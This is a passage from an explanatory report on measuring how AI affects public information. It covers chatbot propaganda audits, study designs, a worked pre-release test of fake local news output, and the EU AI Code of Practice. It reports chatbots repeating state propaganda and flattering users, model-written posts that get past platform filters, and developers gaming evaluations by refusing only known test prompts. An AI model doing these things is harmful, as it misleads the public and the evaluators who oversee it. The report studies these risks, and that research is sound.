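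| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, March 2025 | Pravda network claims | Repeating the claim | About 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda network claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | Russia's war in Ukraine | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | 15–20% in four languages |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
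| NPR, July 2026 | Claims spread by Russia, China and Iran | Failing to debunk the claim | About 25% |

These figures measure different things, since a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to debunk it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises the March 2025 audit for using obscure questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Its own evidence is more limited than the total of 416 responses suggests, because they came from putting 13 questions to four chatbots eight times each, and repeated answers were mostly the same.

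Its most useful finding is that all 34 chatbot answers citing Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, and none were responses to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The paper concludes that data voids, like the one around "engineered famine", caused these citations, and that there was little evidence of grooming.

The two explanations are compatible, however. A propagandist who publishes thousands of articles on subjects nobody else covers is exploiting data voids, and may have created them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested planted content of this kind and found that 73 percent of the chatbot answers that cited or used it carried no warning.

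The data-void explanation does change the likely number of people affected. Google told NPR that questions like those in its audit are rare. If one question in 10,000 concerned such a subject and chatbots failed on a quarter of those, a million questions would produce 25 bad answers. Those answers could still matter if they went to 25 voters in one town asking about a candidate no newspaper covers.

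### Cheaper checking and a pull towards experts

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Chatbots can also save people a lot of work. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found and explained to him the only debunking of some false stories, which was in Turkish.

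This is encouraging after the experiments in which searching for a false story made people more likely to believe it, but those experiments measured people's beliefs, while NPR judged only the answers. Accurate answers also depend on people asking sensible questions. In Stanford HAI's audit, four leading models answered 88 to 96 percent of multiple-choice news questions correctly, but only 19 to 70 percent when the researchers added a false detail to the question.

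Some writers expect a broader benefit. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media took it away. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews argues that AI models lead people towards a shared view of reality because the models learn from similar data.

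For a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 political topics with simulated users, half of whom had political views based on those of real Americans. Grok nudged the users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All of them drew hardliners away from the extremes, and they almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections.

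James Rosen-Birch, writing for UnHerd (2026), objects that no real person changed their mind. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final view as 80 percent of their original view plus 20 percent of the chatbot's. On a scale where 50 is the centre, this formula automatically moves a user at 90 to 84 after a reply at 60. The objection is right about persuasion, but the chatbots did give hardliners more moderate replies, even when they had information about the user's politics. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots simply flatter people.

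Evidence from real people is limited. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 people and found that talking to a chatbot made their views on issues less polarised. But those chatbots opposed each person's most extreme views, which an ordinary chatbot won't do unless someone asks it to. The benefit also depends on what chatbots replace. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues only that chatbots moderate the views of people who use them instead of scrolling a feed. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines but still gets their political news from TikTok wouldn't become more moderate.

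If chatbots draw everyone towards the same answer, they also spread any mistakes in it. The favourable answers about China show that the shared answer can come from a government. The moderating effect is useful only while chatbots have good reporting and research to draw on.

### What to track

To measure the supply of reliable information, researchers can start with events that certainly happened, such as council meetings and court judgments, and check what share of them anybody reported first-hand. This is better than counting articles because AI rewrites can't inflate the share, while the number of articles can rise even as quality falls.

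Researchers should measure visits and revenue per original report, including income from AI licensing, because a publisher can survive losing readers if somebody else pays. They also need to know how often people get an answer without visiting any source, which is close to λ, one of the quantities that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet want researchers to measure. Another of those quantities is the cost of a false story relative to a true one.

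For diversity, researchers can calculate how many equally used sources would be as varied as the real mix:

*effective number of sources = 1 ÷ (the sum of each source's squared share of use)*

Ten sources with equal shares of what people read count as ten, but if one supplies 70 percent and the other nine split the rest equally, they count as only two. Websites that rewrite the same report should count as one source. This measure would also show whether chatbots rely on too few sources. In Stanford HAI's audit, nine of the ten sites that chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although five of the six news services the questions were based on weren't.

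To track how much effort it takes to check claims, researchers could give ordinary people a mix of true and false claims every year and record how long they take to reach the right verdict using their usual tools. They would also need to record accuracy, because people can also reach a wrong verdict quickly and confidently.

Tests of AI answers on contested topics should also mix false claims with true ones that sound equally unlikely. The audits of propaganda asked only about false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got a perfect score. Researchers should ask about each claim in both neutral and leading words, and in several languages. In the Stanford audit, the average score was about 90 percent for most regions but 79 percent for questions in Hindi.

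## Attributing change to AI and building a usable test

A researcher may find that people have become worse at telling true from false, or that a court has fallen behind, without knowing whether AI is the cause. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, held a workshop on this problem and published the results as *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025). Before the workshop, the organisers reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm public information. Over a third included concerns about democratic decision-making, and about a fifth included concerns about a loss of trust in institutions. Only nine reported measuring any impact, and all nine were one-off lab studies, for example of whether people could tell AI content from human work.

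### Four questions, applied to a court

The workshop's sixteen participants settled on four questions that a study should answer:

1. Can the researchers reliably detect which content AI made?
2. What baseline will they compare the present with?
3. Is the system fairly controlled, like a court or a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy?
4. What else influences the system, and how will the researchers account for it?

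Lai and colleagues suggest a way to test whether AI helps guilty defendants dismiss genuine recordings, a form of the liar's dividend. The test would take cases where the defence called the evidence fabricated and compare acquittal rates before and after generative AI arrived.

AI content is easier to detect in court than on the open web, because a court can require both sides to declare how they used AI and can order a forensic examination of a disputed recording. The court system is also controlled enough that researchers can count every case in which a defendant calls a recording fake, using old case files as the baseline. In a hypothetical example, defendants made this claim in 40 of 2,000 cases before generative AI, and courts acquitted 8 of them. In a later set of 2,000 cases, defendants made it in 200, and courts acquitted 50.

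The fourth question is the hardest. Some of the 50 acquittals may be correct, because some recordings really are fake now. Courts may also have started acquitting more people for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of prosecutors. Researchers could check this by looking at cases that depended on fingerprints. If acquittals rose just as much in those cases, fake recordings are probably not the reason.

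The workshop also considered whether false AI content stops people from evacuating before a disaster. Researchers can count who left and who stayed, but people stay because they never got the order, can't afford to go, have pets or have lost their phone signal. Researchers would have to account for all these reasons to isolate the effect of one false post. Lai and colleagues conclude that narrow questions about controlled systems are the most likely to be answered. This is good advice for a single study, but if everyone followed it, researchers would learn a lot about courts and very little about public trust, which was a concern in many of the 86 papers.

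### What randomising individuals misses

A randomised experiment can rule out other causes, but it can't detect an effect of AI that both groups share. Suppose a researcher randomly gives 5,000 people in a region a browser filter that hides AI-written pages, and compares them with 5,000 neighbours who don't have it. If AI pages have already taken so much advertising from the local newspaper that it no longer covers the council, nobody in either group can read about the council, so the experiment won't detect that loss, however serious it is.

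Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, separates two effects that people often confuse. Applied to AI content, they are:

*local effect = outcome if only this person is exposed − outcome if nobody is*

*global effect = outcome if everybody is exposed − outcome if nobody is*

Felton compares a local intervention to persuading one person to quit smoking in a cramped building full of smokers, where that person still breathes everyone else's smoke. His main subject is teenagers' mental health, but he says misinformation and generative AI call for the same distinction.

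Indirect effects can be much larger than direct ones. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook let Americans tell their friends that they had voted. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

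Individual trials can also overstate the effect of a change that reaches everyone. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives the example of a subsidy for college students. A trial with a few students will show that the subsidy makes college more attractive. But if every student gets it, graduates become more common, their wage advantage shrinks, and fewer people enrol than the trial predicted. In one case the paper cites, ignoring this would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten. AI persuasion might work similarly, since a chatbot that wins votes for one campaign may win few once every campaign has one. So no standard multiplier converts an individual effect into a social one.

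Experiments that take something away can also miss effects that last after it is gone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing a language-learning app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone who has spent three years learning to distrust the news probably won't regain that trust after a month with less AI content in their feed, and a newspaper that has closed won't reopen.

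### Comparing whole communities

Felton recommends *cluster-randomised trials*, which assign whole groups rather than individuals to each condition. A social network could switch on a strong filter for AI content in randomly chosen towns and leave it off in others. People who share a newspaper and a council would then be in the same condition, and researchers could measure effects on those institutions as well as on the people.

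Felton's example, which uses schools, is hypothetical, and he expects real trials to be messier. People have friends in other towns, and many won't do what the researchers ask. National newspapers and broadcasters would also serve both sets of towns. Measuring how these outlets respond would require changing what a large part of a country sees.

### A search product that launched in stages

Companies often launch a product in one country before another, which lets researchers compare the two. In May 2024, Google began showing Americans AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above their search results. It didn't do this by default in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the answers. They followed 499,927 articles that exist in both English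 and German.

| Edition | Average monthly visits per article from search engines, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3 percent of their visits, while German articles, which had no AI Overviews, kept 89.2 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 15.7 percent English loss to AI. Dividing the English figure by the German one gives 94.5 percent, so English articles lost about 5.5 percent relative to German ones. A comparison with French articles gave 4.8 percent. The researchers estimated the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

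This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the two editions would have changed by the same proportion without the new product. They moved closely together in the five months before the launch, which supports this assumption, but five months is a short time. The estimate also averages over many people who never saw an AI Overview, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole drop, their visits fell by nearly 14 percent, but that figure is too high if some of the drop came from other countries, where Google launched the feature later in 2024.

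*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found the opposite effect on Reddit, where AI Overviews raised the number of comments by about 10 percent relative to forums with adult content. The estimate was larger when the researchers dated the change from the international launch in August instead of the American one in May. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit may have gained because Google's answers cite it so often. Results from one website therefore can't be relied on to describe the web as a whole. Neither study shows whether readers ended up knowing less, since someone who gets a correct answer from Google has no immediate need to visit Wikipedia.

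### A sudden ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) treated the ban as a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) used it to study software development, and estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately afterwards. Some users got round the ban, which makes the average effect look smaller. If a quarter of users did so and lost no productivity, the fall among the rest would be 8.7 ÷ 0.75, or 11.6 percent.

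Sudden bans are useful to researchers because the people affected didn't choose them. But researchers could have learned little about the effects of high-volume AI content from Italy's ChatGPT ban, because it stopped Italians from writing with ChatGPT but not from reading what people in other countries had written with it. A search engine abruptly changing its rules on mass-produced pages would be a better opportunity, because that changes what people see.

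### Following the same people for years

Some effects may take years to appear, and researchers who run a short study can even get an effect's direction wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that anyone who studied people for only two weeks after they quit smoking would see them become irritable and gain weight, and might conclude that smoking was good for them.

A *panel* follows the same people over a long period. The Reuters Institute's trust survey covers more than a decade, but it is not a panel of this kind. A suitable panel would combine yearly tests of discernment and trust with records of what people read. It would be most informative if it were already running in two countries when a product launched in one of them, because who saw more AI content would then depend largely on the launch rather than on people's own choices. Felton favours combining imperfect methods in this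 way, as do Bak-Coleman and colleagues, because the methods have different weaknesses.

### How many people a study needs

Effects on whole populations are likely to be small for each person, and small effects require large studies. For two equal groups, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5 percent significance level, if:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

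| Effect | An effect of about this size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 120 |
| 0.10 SD | The higher estimate of how much the German picture quiz lowered trust | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | The lower estimate | 6,300 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs. Researchers can reduce that number by measuring everyone beforehand. If people's first and second answers correlate at *r*, the study needs 1 − *r*² times as many people, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts 6,300 to about 1,200. This is probably why the covert-persuasion trial could detect an effect of about 0.05 SD with 2,566 people in its final comparison.

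Randomising communities raises the number again, because neighbours resemble one another and each extra neighbour adds less information. The multiplier is:

*1 + (people measured per community − 1) × ICC*

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between communities. With an ICC of 0.02 and 100 people measured in each town, the sample-size multiplier is 2.98. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD then takes about 18,700 people in 187 towns per group. Measuring 1,000 people in each town lowers that only to 132 towns per group, and measuring more can't bring it below 126. A large platform could run a trial in 250 or more towns, but most universities and regulators couldn't.

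### An assembled test

A developer can't wait for such a trial before every release, but it could build a cheaper test from existing methods. The numbers in the following example are invented. The developer wants to know what would happen if people who run fake local news accounts switched from their current best tool to its new model. The account operators spend $50,000 a month in a region with a million adults, who each see about 1,000 items a month in their feeds.

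The first step is to measure how many more posts per dollar people can make with the new model than with existing tools. Testers use both to write posts that pass for local news, and the developer counts all the costs, including accounts and human editing. The comparison is necessary because the new model isn't responsible for posts that people would have made anyway. The second step is to estimate how many of these posts would reach people. A cooperating platform could run samples through its filters without publishing them, and use its records to estimate views.

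| | Existing tool | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per dollar | 20 | 50 |
| Posts per month | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Share that get past the filters | 10% | 15% |
| Views per post that gets past | 400 | 400 |
| Views per adult per month | 40 | 150 |
| Share of the feed | 4% | 15% |

Output rises 2.5 times but exposure rises 3.75 times, because the new model's posts are also better at evading filters. The table uses 400 views per post throughout, which is probably too pessimistic when there are far more posts.

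The developer then randomly assigns 12,600 people to mock feeds in which these posts make up either 4 or 15 percent of items, and tests everyone after several weeks.

| Outcome | 4% feed | 15% feed | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment (d′) | 1.37 | 1.31 | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) |
| Response bias (c) | −0.16 | −0.11 | +0.05 (+0.03 to +0.07) |
| Trust gap, in points | 30.0 | 29.5 | −0.5 (−1.4 to +0.4) |
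| Reliable items remembered, out of 20 | 6.0 | 5.3 | −0.7 (−0.8 to −0.6) |

People in the 15 percent feed became slightly worse at telling true from false and slightly more sceptical. The effect on the trust gap could be zero. The clearest harm was to attention, since people remembered 12 percent fewer reliable items. The developer should name its main outcome before the test begins, because with four unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent.

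The fourth step measures the load on institutions. Volunteers use each tool to write objections to building plans, and planning officials process them without knowing which tool produced which. Suppose the office can handle 10 objections a day and now receives 8, and the developer expects the new model to raise that to 9. By the simple queue formula, the average wait would double from half a day to a day. If the true figure is 8.2, the wait stays close to half a day, but if it is 9.8, the wait rises to five days.

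Finally, a simulation combines these estimates to show how uncertain the result is. Suppose the real values of posts per dollar, the share that get past the filters and views per post could each be half or twice the estimate. If the three errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. The forecast for the new model then runs from 45 to 500 views per adult, or from 5 to 50 percent of the feed. Publishing this range along with the central figure of 15 percent makes clear that the release could change almost nothing or could make half of what people see fake local news.

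The simulation can also include reactions that multiplication leaves out, such as platforms tightening their filters after a surge in content. But its results deserve little weight unless it has correctly predicted data that its makers held back for testing.

### Before and after release

Before release, the developer can measure output per dollar, the effect of a feed with a given share of AI posts, and the time officials spend on each objection. It can't measure how many people will use the model this way or how platforms will respond.

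A test can also check what the model will do when asked. Akbulut and colleagues count attempts at manipulation whether or not they succeed, partly because the model's behaviour is what evaluators can reliably observe before release. An equivalent test for flooding would be to ask the model for 500 versions of the same objection under different names and see whether it complies.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, propose a similar division of labour for testing AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. Before release, researchers would put the agents into a simulated social network and watch, for example, whether anyone notices and corrects an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event. After release, they would follow users over a long period, or use real-world data to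 see whether reference sources were getting better or worse. This is still a proposal, and the paper acknowledges difficulties. For example, a loss of thinking skills may take years to show, and by then the technology will have changed.

After release, a developer can look for accounts that generate thousands of near-identical texts. Platforms can sample what users view, and institutions can log what they receive. These records are most useful if everyone has agreed beforehand what will trigger a response. In the example, the developer might promise to restrict bulk accounts if fake local news exceeds 10 percent of sampled views.

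A developer could also make its launch easier to study by opening bulk access first in a randomly chosen set of language regions. This would allow a cleaner comparison than Google's launch did. A developer that lets anyone download its model has fewer options because it gets no usage records and can't recall the model, so it has good reason to plan for the worse end of the forecast.

### One number or several

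A regulator might want to combine these results into a single index of epistemic harm. One number is easy to compare across models and years, and a regulator has to make a single decision about a release. Freedom House, which assesses freedom in each country on 25 factors, is a loose precedent.

The trouble begins with the weights. Suppose two models receive these invented harm scores out of 10:

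| | Confusion | Distrust | Attention exhaustion | Institutional load | Equal weights | Double weight on confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.25 | 3.0 |

Model B is worse if the harms are weighted equally, and Model A is worse if confusion counts double. No experiment can determine which weights are right, because the choice depends on how much a person cares about confused voters compared with a slow planning office.

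People also disagree about what counts as harm. Marchal and colleagues observe that some people want almost no limits on speech, while others want protection from harmful speech. Some would prioritize a shared body of well-supported facts, and others would prioritize including perspectives that experts have neglected. Marchal and colleagues call measuring the epistemic health of a whole society an open problem.

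Companies would also have a reason to improve the index without reducing the harm. If the index rewarded low belief in false headlines, a developer could score well by making people distrust everything. If the test prompts became known, a developer could train its model to refuse those and little else.

Separate results, each with its own limit, are better than a single index for deciding about a particular model. A regulator can then object to a large increase in institutional load even if discernment improved. If a government wants one number, it should publish the components and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. It should also keep some test items secret and replace them regularly.

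### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union already asks developers of the most advanced models to assess a similar risk. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is "harmful manipulation", which it defines as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

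For each of these risks, a signatory has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. The tests may include simulations, and the estimates may be in words or numbers. The signatory must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

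The Code counts the number of users and the ability to generate content at scale as possible sources of risk, and lists increasing with a model's reach as a characteristic of systemic risk. Its definition of harmful manipulation requires strategic distortion, so it would cover a propaganda campaign that floods a country with contradictory stories, but not millions of people publishing careless AI text for ordinary reasons.

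A signatory might still have to consider that second case under the Code's broader heading of risks to society as a whole. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older models can already fill a website with plausible text. Companies may add estimates of harm, but the required tiers must describe what the model can do, which also pushes companies towards testing persuasion. A developer could therefore comply fully by measuring one conversation at a time.

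The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the Code's mention of democratic processes but calls its treatment of them too vague, especially on elections and civic participation. Putting the Code into practice may supply some of the missing detail. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the EU's AI Office explained how analysing the use of models after release could help companies assess systemic risks. The assembled test lacks this kind of data before release.

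### Who is responsible for diffuse harm

Some people would object that none of this belongs in the assessment of a model. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it dropped persuasion from its framework and called for solutions across society. Platforms decide what people see, and institutions decide what they will accept. A propagandist refused by one developer can usually find another tool. Before DC Weekly's operators used AI, they filled their site by copying other people's articles.

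The invented example supports part of this objection. If the platforms let through 4 percent of the new model's posts instead of 15 percent, views would fall back to 40 per adult, so the release would have no effect on exposure. No change to the model could reduce views of posts that people make with other tools. Marchal and colleagues also say that changes to models can't protect public knowledge on their own. They want investment in education, journalism and libraries, and a public process for deciding how much error is acceptable.

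But if every company can use the objection, it could excuse a large combined effect. Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds about 1 percentage point of fake local news to people's feeds. Each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, although together they raised the share from 4 to 14 percent. A regulator that tests each model against the others already on the market may approve all ten, so it also needs to track the total by requiring developers to report the same usage figures and adding them up.

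The excuse that a competitor would do it anyway has also come up in EU discussions. Some companies' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover when a company may go further because a rival has released something unsafe. CADE reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

Sometimes the developer and the platform are the same company. Google makes the model that writes AI Overviews and decides where they appear, so the visits that Wikipedia lost can be traced to one firm's product. In other cases, it makes sense to divide the work by who has the information. Developers can measure what their models add to output and how customers use them, platforms can measure exposure, and institutions can record their own backlogs. No company has much reason to pay for years of surveys in places where its product hasn't launched, so governments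 or charitable foundations will probably have to fund the baseline.
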